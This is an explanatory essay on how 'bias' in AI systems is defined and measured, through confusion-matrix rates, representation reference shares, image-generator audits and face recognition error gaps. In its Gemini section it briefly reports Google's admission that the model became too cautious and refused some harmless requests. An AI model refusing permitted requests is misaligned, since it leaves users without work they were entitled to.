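# Three conceptions of bias in AI systems: representation, equal performance and well-distributed error

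## What do people mean when they call an AI system biased?

In everyday speech, an artificial intelligence (AI) system is biased when it treats some group of people worse than it should. Employers use AI to rank job applicants, welfare offices to pick out claims for checking, hospitals to estimate who will fall ill and police forces to match faces with photographs. Critics have called all these kinds of system biased, but they do not all have the same fault in mind. Most of their criticisms rest on one of three conceptions of bias, and a system can be unbiased under one conception but plainly biased under another.

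Under the representation conception, a system is biased if a group's share of the system's data, outputs or selections differs from a chosen reference share. For example, someone may use this conception when they ask an image generator for pictures of doctors and complain that hardly any of them are women.

A system is biased in the equal performance sense if it does its task better for one group than for another. Someone who says "That voice assistant can't understand people with my accent" is claiming this kind of bias.

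Under the well-distributed error conception, a system is biased if its harmful mistakes fall more heavily on one group. For example, someone might complain that "the fraud software keeps accusing honest people from our part of town".

### Statistical bias and prejudice

Statisticians call an estimator biased if its average value differs from the true value of what it estimates, a definition that involves no social groups. The introduction to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) gives the example of a retailer whose predicted delivery times are consistently a few hours too early. The textbook mostly avoids the word "bias" in its social sense, because different disciplines understand it differently, and uses "demographic disparities" instead.

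Engineers also use "bias" to mean an adjustable number in a neural network that helps set how strong a signal must be before it counts, or simply a tendency, such as autocorrect's tendency to replace "teh" with "the". Emory and Grossman (2026) warn lawyers about both uses in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*. They give the example of a die weighted toward six, which is unfair to the other players in a gambling game but harms nobody in a classroom exercise where the whole class earns marks for rolling sixes.

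Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, analyzed the abstracts of 6,520 articles with a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. They found 18 topics and two conceptions of bias that cut across them. The technical conception concerns how well algorithms perform, and the sociotechnical one concerns social and ethical consequences. In some articles, bias meant a statistical parameter to tune. Because the search started from the word "bias" alone, it was bound to return articles that used the word in different senses. Even so, a researcher who reports having reduced bias may not have addressed how a system treats different groups of people.

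Researchers disagree about how the statistical and social senses of bias relate. Emory and Grossman hold that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define bias as systematic deviation from some norm and point out that predictions can meet a statistical norm while failing a moral one. Their running example is a university that predicts which students will succeed. If racism at the university held back students from some groups in the past, a model that faithfully reproduces the record has no statistical error relative to that record, but it will still give low scores to new students from the same groups. Fazelpour and Danks seem to be right, because Emory and Grossman's claim is true only if "statistical bias" is broadened to include an accurate record of an unjust state of affairs.

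Prejudice is different again, since it is an attitude, and a disparity can arise without one. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite a 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery, which found that in many US cities a white resident was more than twice as likely as a Black resident to live where Amazon offered the service. Amazon answered that it had based its decisions on efficiency and cost and that race was not an explicit factor, which could be true despite the disparity. US courts likewise distinguish "disparate treatment", decisions that intentionally disadvantage a protected group, from "disparate impact", neutral-looking practices with discriminatory effects. Deleting the race or sex column from the data may not remove a disparity, because many details that each correlate only slightly with a person's sex, such as the websites in a browsing history, can together predict it quite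 accurately, as the same textbook's chapter on *Classification* explains.

### A tool that flags benefit applications

A single invented case can illustrate the measures behind all three conceptions. A welfare office receives 2,000 applications for a benefit, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. Some applications contain an error that would change the payment. An AI tool scores how likely each application is to contain such an error, and flags the application for checking if the score exceeds a threshold. Flagged applicants must produce bank statements and answer questions while they wait for their money.

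To evaluate the tool, the office checks every application, flagged or not, and records whether it found an error. These records are the ground truth, meaning the answers used to judge whether a system's output is right or wrong. A group's base rate is the share of the group for whom the thing being predicted is true. Here, 500 of group A's applications and 200 of group B's contain an error, so the base rates are 50% and 20%.

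Setting the flags against the ground truth sorts each group into four cells, which together make up a confusion matrix.

| Cell | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): flagged, error found | 400 | 100 |
| False negatives (FN): not flagged, error found | 100 | 100 |
| False positives (FP): flagged, no error | 100 | 100 |
| True negatives (TN): not flagged, no error | 400 | 700 |

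"Positive" means only that the tool flagged the application, which is bad for the applicant. In hiring, the positive outcome is usually the job offer, so a false negative is the mistake that harms the applicant. *Classification* calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion, and anyone reading an audit should first check which outcome its writers counted as positive.

Every rate in common use comes from dividing some of these cells by others.

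| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: applicants with an error, out of the whole group | (TP + FN) / all | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate: flagged applicants, out of the whole group | (TP + FP) / all | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy: correct outputs, out of the whole group | (TP + TN) / all | 80% | 80% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged applicants, out of the whole group | FP / all | 10% | 10% |
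| False positive rate: wrongly flagged applicants, out of those with no error | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 12.5% |
| False negative rate: missed applicants, out of those with an error | FN / (FN + TP) | 20% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value: rightly flagged applicants, out of all flagged | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 50% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged applicants, out of all flagged | FP / (TP + FP) | 20% | 50% |
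| Negative predictive value: applicants with no error, out of all not flagged | TN / (TN + FN) | 80% | 87.5% |

Three of these rows count the same people, the 100 applicants in each group whom the tool wrongly flagged, but divide them by different totals. Divided by the whole group, they give a false positive share of 10% for both groups. Divided by the applicants who made no error, they give a false positive rate of 20% for group A and 12.5% for group B, so group A fares worse. Divided by the flagged applicants, they give 20% for group A and 50% for group B, so group B fares worse. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group with no error, which is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 for group A and 0.125 × 0.80 = 0.10 for group B.

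The false positive share is the least familiar of the three. Lighthouse Reports sets it out alongside the selection rate, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology behind an investigation of a real welfare fraud tool.

Even specialists mix up the denominators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry defines the false positive rate as the share of people predicted to have a trait who don't have it, which is the false discovery rate. With the numbers above, that mistake would change which group appears to be harmed. Non-specialists can misunderstand the measures without noticing. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) reports a study in which 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers used a dashboard of fairness measures. How well participants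 felt they understood the measures correlated only weakly with how well they did, and the human-resources employees judged their own understanding no more accurately than the job seekers did. Only time spent on the task predicted whether a participant correctly identified the group facing bias.

### What the numbers depend on

Every figure in the second table except the base rate depends on the threshold, which somebody at the office chose. A higher threshold flags fewer applications, which means fewer needless checks but more missed errors. Suppose the score is the true probability *p* that an application contains an error, and the office considers a needless check three times as bad as a missed error. The expected loss is then 3 × (1 − *p*) from flagging and *p* from not flagging, so the office should flag only when *p* exceeds three-quarters. If it considered the two mistakes equally bad,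 the cut-off would be one-half. Setting a threshold therefore involves a judgement about whose inconvenience matters and how much, even when an engineer sets it by default.

Another measure, calibration, applies to the risk scores before any threshold is set. Scores are calibrated if the observed frequency of the outcome at each score is the same in every group. For example, if 70% of group A's applicants with a certain score turn out to have made an error, so do 70% of group B's applicants with that score. Calibrated scores do not guarantee equal positive predictive values, because one group's flagged applicants may mostly have scores just above the threshold and the other's far above it.

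Fazelpour and Danks describe the ground truth as often a biased proxy for what people care about. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the standard example of arrests, which stand in for crimes and carry over any discrimination in policing. In the invented case, if the office's checkers had been too harsh on group A, and 100 of its 400 "true positives" had made no error, the group would have 200 false positives among 600 error-free applicants. Nobody could detect this from the office's records. The group's false positive rate would be 33% rather than the recorded 20%, and the tool's accuracy for the group would be 70% rather than 80%.

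Most real offices would also lack half of the first table, because they check only the applications that the tool flags and never learn how many unflagged applications contained errors. Fazelpour and Danks discuss this as the selective labels problem. Such an office can work out its selection rates, positive predictive values, false discovery rates and false positive shares, but not its accuracy, false positive rate, false negative rate or base rates. No one can check claims or denials of bias that depend on these missing figures until the office investigates a random sample of unflagged applications.

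### "Biased" and "unbiased", both truthfully

Now suppose the tool becomes the subject of public debate. The office's spokesperson calls it unbiased and correctly says that, in each group, it is right about eight applicants in ten and needlessly troubles one in ten.

A lawyer for group A replies that group A makes up half of the applicants but 71% of those flagged (500 of 700). She adds that among applicants who made no mistake, those in group A are 1.6 times as likely to face a check as those in group B. Both claims are true, but the first applies Representation and the second applies Well-distributed error.

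A lawyer for group B also has a case. Half of the tool's flags for group B are wrong, compared with one in five for group A. The tool also misses half of the errors in group B's applications. The table doesn't show whether these misses hurt anyone, but they do considerable harm if the errors are underpayments, or overpayments that the state will later reclaim with penalties.

The spokesperson could answer the lawyer for group A with another comparison of shares. Group A submitted 500 of the 700 applications that contained errors, or 71%, which is also its share of the flagged applications. It is heavily over-represented among flagged applications relative to its share of applicants, but not relative to its share of applications with errors. A statistician who used the flags to estimate how many applications with errors each group submitted would get exactly the right totals, 500 and 200,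 and would call the estimate unbiased.

The claim about equal accuracy is the weakest of these claims, though. A tool that flagged nobody would be right about 80% of group B, since 800 of its 1,000 applications contain no error, but only 50% of group A. The real tool is 30 percentage points more accurate than that for group A and no more accurate for group B, so it is hard to say it works equally well for both. *Classification* gives a more extreme example, in which a predictor that always forecasts no fatal traffic accident is almost always correct but has no value for assessing risk.

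These people all have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about which comparison matters for benefit checks, and more data of the same kind would not settle that. The best-known public dispute over a biased algorithm, about the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending, was much the same. Better engineering could not satisfy everyone either, because when base rates differ between groups, only a perfect predictor can equalise both the error rates and the predictive values.

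### Other ways of dividing the subject

The three-way division is a working one, and researchers have divided the subject differently. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) sorts 415 papers under two notions of bias, uneven performance across groups and dependence of a model's predictions on group membership. It places equal accuracy and equalized odds (equal false positive and false negative rates across groups) under uneven performance, and demographic parity (equal selection rates) under dependence. The first notion therefore covers Equal performance and much of Well-distributed error, while the second covers one part of Representation.

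Li and colleagues found that researchers badly confuse unequal performance across groups with dependence on group membership. Some papers open with face recognition that works worse for certain groups, then try to fix dependence instead. The label "dataset bias" refers to uneven performance in some papers and dependence in others. Li and colleagues explain the confusion partly by the word's history. Bias first meant that a human decision-maker took account of race or sex, and it came to include unequal performance later, as people began to judge software by how well it worked.

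To show that the faults can occur separately, they trained simple classifiers on artificial data. One was 100% accurate for one group and 65% accurate for the other, but gave a positive prediction to a third of each. Another was 86% accurate for both groups, but gave a positive prediction to 36% of one and 65% of the other. The demonstration is convincing for accuracy, the only performance measure they compared there. Their formal definition is much stricter, because under it a gap on any performance measure is bias. By that definition, the benefits tool is biased in both ways, despite its matching 80%.

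The confusion extends to people who build software. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* and report that some initially confused fairness with accuracy. The researchers themselves treat "statistical parity" and "demographic parity" as one criterion in the introduction and as two conflicting criteria a few pages later.

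Waters and Honenberger (2025) give a more general account in *AI biases as asymmetries*. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, they define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". They prefer this to the looser "deviation from a standard", under which any crime would count as a bias, because crimes deviate from the law. On their account, many biases are harmless or even desirable. For example, a hospital should give more care to patients at higher risk, even though this treats people unequally. A bias becomes unacceptable when it makes a system inaccurate, treats people unfairly or breaks a valid rule of reasoning. They advise anyone who alleges bias to name the symmetry that the system breaks and say why breaking it is bad in that setting. Doing so would have helped the lawyers and the spokesperson understand each other sooner. The definition is less help with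 the harder task of deciding which symmetries a benefits office owes its applicants.

Textbooks usually use three statistical criteria. *Classification* states them in terms of the score or decision *R*, the group *A* and the true outcome *Y*.

| Criterion | Formal condition | For a yes-or-no tool | Nearest conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | *R* is independent of *A* | Equal selection rates (demographic parity) | Representation, where the reference is an equal rate of selection |
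| Separation | *R* is independent of *A*, given *Y* | Equal false positive and false negative rates (equalized odds) | Well-distributed error |
| Sufficiency | *Y* is independent of *A*, given *R* | Equal positive and negative predictive values | Equal performance, in the sense that an output is equally reliable for each group |

Sufficiency is close to calibration within each group, and Benger and Ligett also pair the two in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*. The three criteria match the three conceptions only loosely. Representation also covers who appears in training data and in generated pictures, where there may be no decision to equalise. Equal performance includes plain accuracy, which is not one of the three criteria. The benefits tool fails independence, separation and sufficiency, yet its accuracy and false positive share are identical for the two groups.

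Some complaints fall outside all of these schemes. One appeals to individual fairness, the principle that similar individuals should receive similar outcomes, whatever their group. Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2026) reports a deeper objection from Black feminist scholars and scholars of science and technology, who argue that the term itself makes racism or misogyny sound like a technical accident and leaves out who holds power over the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes comparative complaints, about how one group fares compared with another, from non-comparative ones, about treatment that is worse than a person is due. All three conceptions of bias are comparative. An applicant from group B whom the tool wrongly flagged might object that no office should act on flags that are wrong half the time. Telling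 him that group A's flags were just as bad would not answer his objection.

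## When is a group fairly represented in an AI system?

A claim that a group is badly represented may be about a system's training or test data, the content it shows or generates, or the people it selects. Representation is measured differently in each case, but most disputes are about the reference share, which is the proportion the group's actual share is compared with.

### Data, content and selections

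For data, the simplest measure is the group's share of the records minus its reference share. If women make up 30% of the patients in a medical dataset and 50% of the patients a hospital treats, the gap is −20 percentage points.

A gap of zero can still leave too few records to learn from. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Bias in Data*, imagine a medical dataset about adults aged 18 to 60, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. A perfect random sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 pregnant people, and a model trained on it would probably be less reliable for them. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that researchers use "representation bias" both for a disproportionate sample and for a proportionate one in which a small group gets worse results. The remedies conflict, because adding more pregnant people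 makes the dataset less proportionate. (Whether balanced data actually makes a system equally accurate for everyone is a separate question.)

Content usually falls into more than two categories, so auditors compare whole distributions. One common measure is the total variation distance between the observed shares *P* and the reference shares *Q*:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*Pᵢ* − *Qᵢ*|

The distance is 0 if the distributions match and 1 if they do not overlap. It equals the fraction of the pictures that someone would have to replace to make the distributions match.

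OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports the apparent race of people in pictures of individuals, generated from prompts such as "a doctor". With OpenAI's older generator, DALL·E 3, 90% of the people looked white and none looked Black. With its successor, 4o image generation, 67% looked white and 19% looked Black. The distance from equal shares across the card's seven racial categories fell from 0.76 to 0.57.

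OpenAI tracks its progress by Shannon entropy, a measure of spread that is highest when all categories are equally common. Treating higher entropy as better in effect makes equal shares the reference, which here means one-seventh for each category. Few people would argue that this is the right mix, and OpenAI itself denies that any single correct balance follows from its data.

For selections, the measure is demographic parity. Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020), in *No computation without representation*, write the departure from it as

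|P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0)|

where *Ŷ* = 1 means that the system selects a person and *A* is the person's group. The benefits tool in the invented case flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it misses parity by 30 percentage points. US regulators apply a looser test of the same kind to hiring, the four-fifths rule.

Demographic parity implicitly uses the pool of candidates as the reference for fair representation. If a system selects all groups at the same rate, each group's share of the people selected equals its share of the pool. Suppose an employer receives 800 applications from men and 200 from women and hires a tenth of each group. Hiring these 80 men and 20 women satisfies demographic parity, even if half the qualified people in town are women.

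Shahbazi and colleagues also describe a conditional version, which requires equal rates only among people who share some legitimate attribute, such as a qualification. Someone then has to decide which attributes are legitimate.

### Competing senses of "representative"

Fair representation is hard to define partly because "representative" has several meanings. Chasalow and Levy trace the word's history and find that people have used it to mean a typical example, a miniature with the same proportions as the whole, and, more loosely, good coverage or inclusion.

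The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to his international colleagues in 1895, wanted a sample to be a miniature of the population. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the term "representative" to the sampling method rather than the sample. On his account, a representative method can produce a sample with far too many people from a small group, because statisticians who know each person's chance of selection can correct for this with weights. That correction works for surveys, but people look at a page of generated pictures without reweighting it.

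No sample can match the whole population on every variable, so somebody has to choose which variables matter, and their ideals can influence the choice. Chasalow and Levy illustrate the problem with a short story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a group tries to form a congress of the whole world. Its members can't agree whether a certain rancher would represent cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards. For *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of American life, Robert and Helen Lynd looked for a city as representative as possible. They chose Muncie, Indiana, partly because it had few Black and foreign-born residents, and then left its Black residents out of their results.

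Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word *representative* "can rarely stand alone". A dataset or a set of pictures is representative of a particular population in a particular respect, and a claim that doesn't specify both is too vague to check.

### Choosing the reference share

The general population is the obvious reference when a prompt asks for "a person", but a group's share of the population would differ between the world, the United States and the user's own city.

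For a system that makes decisions about people, the affected population usually makes more sense. Chasalow and Levy observe that those who want the public involved in designing such systems usually mean people with direct experience of the system, and rarely a national cross-section. For a benefits tool, these are presumably the claimants, but one could add their children, or people who didn't apply because the form put them off.

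Most researchers compare pictures of people at work with the people who currently hold the occupation. Official statistics make this comparison easy to check, but they also record the results of past exclusion, so a system that matches them exactly will present those results as normal.

Equal shares avoid that problem and are simple to state. They also make sense for test data, which needs enough cases from every group to measure performance. Chasalow and Levy cite Raji and Buolamwini's proposal for "user-representative" datasets, in which every subgroup of users has the same number of examples, however small the subgroup is in real life. But equal shares can give a badly wrong picture of the world.

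The last candidate is an ideal, such as the share a group would have had without discrimination. Nobody can look this number up, but people have had good reasons to appeal to it. In the 1880s, US life insurers charged Black customers the standard price for two-thirds of the standard benefit and defended this with mortality figures. Chasalow and Levy recount that activists replied that the figures came from the era of slavery and could change. They also argued that equal insurance was a right regardless of the figures. By the second argument, current statistics are the wrong reference even when they are accurate.

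Using official statistics as the reference also involves choices. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) prompted four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of a "cleaner", and 8–20% of the results showed women. US labor statistics have no single category for cleaners. Women are about 29% of janitors and building cleaners but about 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners, so the shortfall is 9 to 21 points against the first group and 69 to 81 against the second. Gupta and Brown use a weighted average of 46%, which should give a gap of 26 to 38 points. They report 26 to 42, but 42 is the largest gap from 50%, so they may have switched references by mistake. Women are underrepresented by every one of these measures, but the size of the bias depends heavily on which occupations count as cleaning.

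### Image search for occupations

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, made an early comparison between the share of women in image results for an occupation and the share in US labor statistics. In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each of 96 occupations, and three crowd workers labeled the people in each image. They dropped occupations whose results were hard to label or irrelevant (a search for "dishwasher" mostly returned machines), which left 45.

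The University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015) reports that women were 11% of the CEOs in image search results but 27% of actual US CEOs, and 25% of the authors in the images but 56% of actual authors. Women were overrepresented among telemarketers, at 64% in the images and 50% in the job. For nearly half the occupations, however, the two shares were within five points of each other. Overall, Kay and colleagues estimated that an occupation with 50% women would have about 45% women in its images. They found weaker evidence (p = 0.06) that search results exaggerated whichever gender was already in the majority.

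To test whether the gender balance of search results affects people's beliefs, researchers asked people to estimate the share of women in various occupations. Two weeks later, the same people saw search results with an altered gender balance and estimated again. The altered results accounted for about 7% of the second estimate on average. The effect was small, but it came from a single viewing, and the study did not test whether it lasted.

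Kay and colleagues describe three ways to adjust search results: exaggerate the stereotype, match the workforce or balance the genders. They decline to choose among the three. Their participants gave higher ratings to results that fitted the stereotype, so a company that tuned its search engine to please users might end up exaggerating the stereotype. They also note that a search engine can reproduce biases in its source material by indexing it faithfully. Its results would then represent the web but not the workforce.

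Fair representation also depends on how a group is portrayed, not only on its share of the results. Many of the women who turned up in searches for "construction worker" were models in skimpy costumes and hard hats. These images still count towards women's share, so adding more of them would make the results look fairer.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, measured a different kind of distortion, in how old people look. In nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb and other sources, Guilbeault and colleagues found that women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles. US Census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work. (ChatGPT made the same kind of error when it wrote 40,000 résumés, making women 1.6 years younger on average, as Nature Asia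 reports.)

Age is a good test because it mostly avoids the dispute over which reference to compare images against. The age gap between women and men should be about zero whether one wants images to match the workforce or to treat women and men alike.

### Audits of image generators

Early image generators did worse than Google's search results had. A 2023 Bloomberg audit of Stable Diffusion found women in only 7% of its pictures of doctors, while 39% of US doctors were women, according to Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*.

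Gupta and Brown then compared four older versions of Stable Diffusion. They generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations and used the program DeepFace to label the gender of the person shown. A human check of 50 images agreed with 48 of the labels. Men appeared in 76.4% of the images. In the labor statistics, the 20 occupations average almost exactly 50% women, so men were overrepresented overall whether the images are compared with the workforce or with equal shares.

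The two references differ for individual occupations. The last row of this table is calculated from the labor statistics that Gupta and Brown list.

| Generator | Men in images | Average distance from 50% (points) | Average gap between women's share of images and of the workforce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | −27.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | −27.6 |
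| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 32.5 | −31.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | −20.4 |
| Imaginary generator that matches the workforce exactly | about 50% | 31.0 | 0 |

The oldest of the four versions is the least biased by a very small margin when measured against equal shares, but the newest is clearly the least biased when measured against the workforce. The imaginary generator, which makes no errors about who does which job, is further from equal shares than either of them, because most nurses are women and most mechanics are men. Gupta and Brown call the distance from 50% a "stereotype score", a misleading name because a generator can get a bad score by being accurate.

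Newer commercial systems are not reliably better. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as they stood in January 2026, with four prompts that mention no gender, race or job. Each system made 400 images per prompt. DeepFace classified 93.7% of the people from Google's system as women and 70.6% of those from OpenAI's as men. Pooling the two gives 61.5% women, a mild imbalance that matches neither system. OpenAI's results depended heavily on the prompt's wording, with 99.2% men for "a human being" but only 27.5% for "someone".

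Race varied much less. DeepFace classified 96.4% of all the people as white, and none of the 1,600 from Google's system as Black. Its classifications are rough, but the white share of the population is far below 96% in both the world and the United States, so the choice of reference population hardly matters here.

A group's overall share can also hide a lack of variety among pictures from the same prompt. In OpenAI's 2025 figures for 4o image generation, 21% of the individuals were women, but only 46% of the prompts produced both genders in 20 attempts. The rest produced only one. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that another generator, Midjourney, depicted a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations, although women are 47.1% of employed people in the US. At least seven of the 11 are jobs that mostly women do. The majority gender is the most likely guess for a single picture, but if a generator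 makes that guess every time, an occupation that is 40% women will appear to have none. This bias is visible only across a set of pictures, because no individual picture is wrong.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) contain no comparable figures, so outsiders who want to know how these systems represent people have to generate and count the pictures themselves.

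Giving each group the right share of a system's outputs does not guarantee fair representation. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 generators with prompts that named a racial, ethnic or national category and a sex, then scored the generated faces with two programs trained on human ratings of attractiveness. In every generator, "White" prompts produced higher-scoring faces than "Black" prompts. The programs might favor white faces, but the gap was about twice as large among generated faces as among photographs of real people. Counting shares would not have revealed this gap, because the researchers set each group's share through the prompts.

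### The Gemini episode of February 2024

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini drew racially mixed groups when they asked for German soldiers of 1943 or the founding fathers of the United States. Google soon stopped it from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He added that the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

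Google and its critics were both concerned with representation, but they used different references. A request for "a doctor" has several defensible references, and a varied set of images suits most of them. "The founding fathers" refers to particular men, so the reference is the historical record of what they looked like. Google's engineers had used a reference suited to the first request for the second one as well.

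A picture that puts Black and Native American men among the founders hides the fact that the real founders shut them out. People from those groups have as much reason as anyone to object to it, so minorities' interests and accuracy don't conflict here.

OpenAI's 2025 system card reports separate tests for the two kinds of request. For prompts like "a doctor", more variety counts as better. For prompts like "the founding fathers", OpenAI expects no variation, and 4o image generation matched the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. This division is sensible, but many requests fall between the two kinds. Surgeons in the 1950s, for example, were mostly but not entirely male, and neither test defines a correct output for a request to show one.

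Asking for diversity in the prompt is also an unreliable fix. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) describes a pilot study of five occupations in which such instructions made the output of Google's Imagen 4.0 much more varied but had little effect on DALL·E 3. With xAI's Grok-2 Image, they often overcorrected, replacing one uniform set of people with another.

### Strengths and objections

Counting shares has the great practical advantage of requiring no ground truth. Shahbazi and colleagues note that demographic parity depends only on the model's outputs. Anyone with an account can therefore audit an image generator. If discrimination shaped the recorded answers, it distorts measured accuracy and error rates but not selection rates. The prompt "draw a doctor" has no correct answer, so it's hard to see how one would detect a stereotype without counting shares.

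Auditors still have to know who belongs to which group. For generated faces, they must rely on software or human raters to judge gender and race by appearance, usually with only two gender options.

Critics object that comparing shares does not show whether the selections are correct. Suppose the benefits office flags 350 applications from each group, although 500 of group A's contain errors and only 200 of group B's do. Even with a perfect tool, it would miss 150 applications with errors from group A and needlessly flag 150 correct ones from group B.

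A defender can reply that this assumes the base rates are accurate. If harsh checking inflated group A's figure, equal flagging might be closer to the truth. This reply is good when there is evidence of harsh checking, but unequal selection rates alone are not evidence of it.

A related objection is that an organization can meet the required shares with arbitrary picks. The office could choose its 350 people from group A by risk score and its 350 from group B by lottery. The selection rates would be equal, but about 280 of those flagged in group B would have done nothing wrong. Doing this in hiring could cause lasting damage, because an employer who chose men carefully and women at random would probably find that the women performed worse, and might take this as proof that it had been right to doubt them.

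Supporters of parity can answer that they never meant it to be the only check, and that also checking the quality of selections within each group would reveal the lottery. That's true, but it means parity alone is not enough. The objection is weaker where selection is meant to be random, as with jury pools, because nobody is trying to pick the best candidates.

Kuhlman and colleagues raise a harder problem, which can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. A hospital may satisfy parity by treating the same proportion of patients from every group, yet some groups may still fare worse for reasons missing from the data, such as doctors' distrust of certain patients' use of pain medication. If one group is also sicker, equal treatment rates leave more of its members without the care they need. The natural remedy is to compare each group's share of treatment with its share of the patients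 who need treatment, rather than its share of all patients. But this requires establishing who needs treatment, so the measure now depends on a ground truth.

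## What does it take for a system to work equally well for every group?

Testing whether a system performs equally well for every group requires a ground truth, a set of answers already known to be correct. Face recognition became the standard example partly because people rarely dispute whether two photographs show the same person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* adopts the equal-performance conception and uses "bias" and "differential performance" interchangeably.

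### Disaggregated evaluation

To look for such differences, evaluators run a disaggregated evaluation, measuring and reporting performance separately for each group. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) call the idea conceptually simple but warn that evaluators' choices influence the results.

One choice is the metric. Li and colleagues list eleven that researchers use, and, as with the benefits tool, the choice can reverse which group the system seems to serve better. A face recognition system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. It makes a false match when it matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests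 of these systems. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that a system usually applies one threshold to everybody. If photographs from one group tend to get higher scores, that group has more false matches but fewer false non-matches, so the system works worse for it by one metric and better by the other.

The evaluators then split the test set by group, so they need to know which group each person belongs to. Li and colleagues reviewed 253 papers on uneven performance, all of which used data with group labels. NIST has no detailed records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth instead and picks countries with little recent migration from other continents. The Federation of American Scientists points out that it isn't clear whether to compare Black people with white people or darker skin with lighter skin, and that nobody knows whether performance differs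 between, say, Vietnamese and Korean people.

Finally, the evaluators compute the gap and its uncertainty. Suppose an office tests a face recognition gate on 500 women and 500 men, and it fails to recognize 40 of the women (8%) and 20 of the men (4%). For two groups of sizes *n₁* and *n₂* with error rates *p₁* and *p₂*, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is

(*p₁* − *p₂*) ± 1.96 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n₂*)

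The gap here is 4 percentage points, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.9, so the gate very probably works worse for women.

Now suppose the office looks at an intersectional group, one defined by several attributes at once. The test included 25 women over 65 with dark skin, and the gate failed to recognize three of them, or 12%, which is three times the men's rate. But the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from 4% to 30%, so the true rate could be the same as the men's or seven times as high. To estimate it to within 2 points, the office would need to test about 1,000 such women.

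Evaluators who check many groups should also expect some false alarms. NIST's one-to-one tests, which compare pairs of photographs, cover 50 combinations of region, age and sex. If each combination gets a 95% confidence interval, two or three of the 50 intervals can be expected to miss the true rate by chance. The group with the worst result on a small test may therefore be there only by chance, and a second test on new people would help show whether it was.

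### Ratios and differences

The gap in the gate's error rates can be stated as a difference of 4 percentage points or as a ratio of two to one. When errors are rare, the ratio can seem large even though the difference seems small. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* discusses an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, which is ten times the rate for white men but 0.09 percentage points higher. The association, which represents the industry, stresses that the rate for Black women is still only a tenth of one percent.

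Neither form is safe by itself. Consider two invented systems:

| System | Errors, group 1 | Errors, group 2 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 points |
| Y | 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 points |

Y is much fairer than X when judged by the ratio, although both groups would be better off with X. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports on research by the company Fime and academic partners into why no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition systems, and the table shows one reason.

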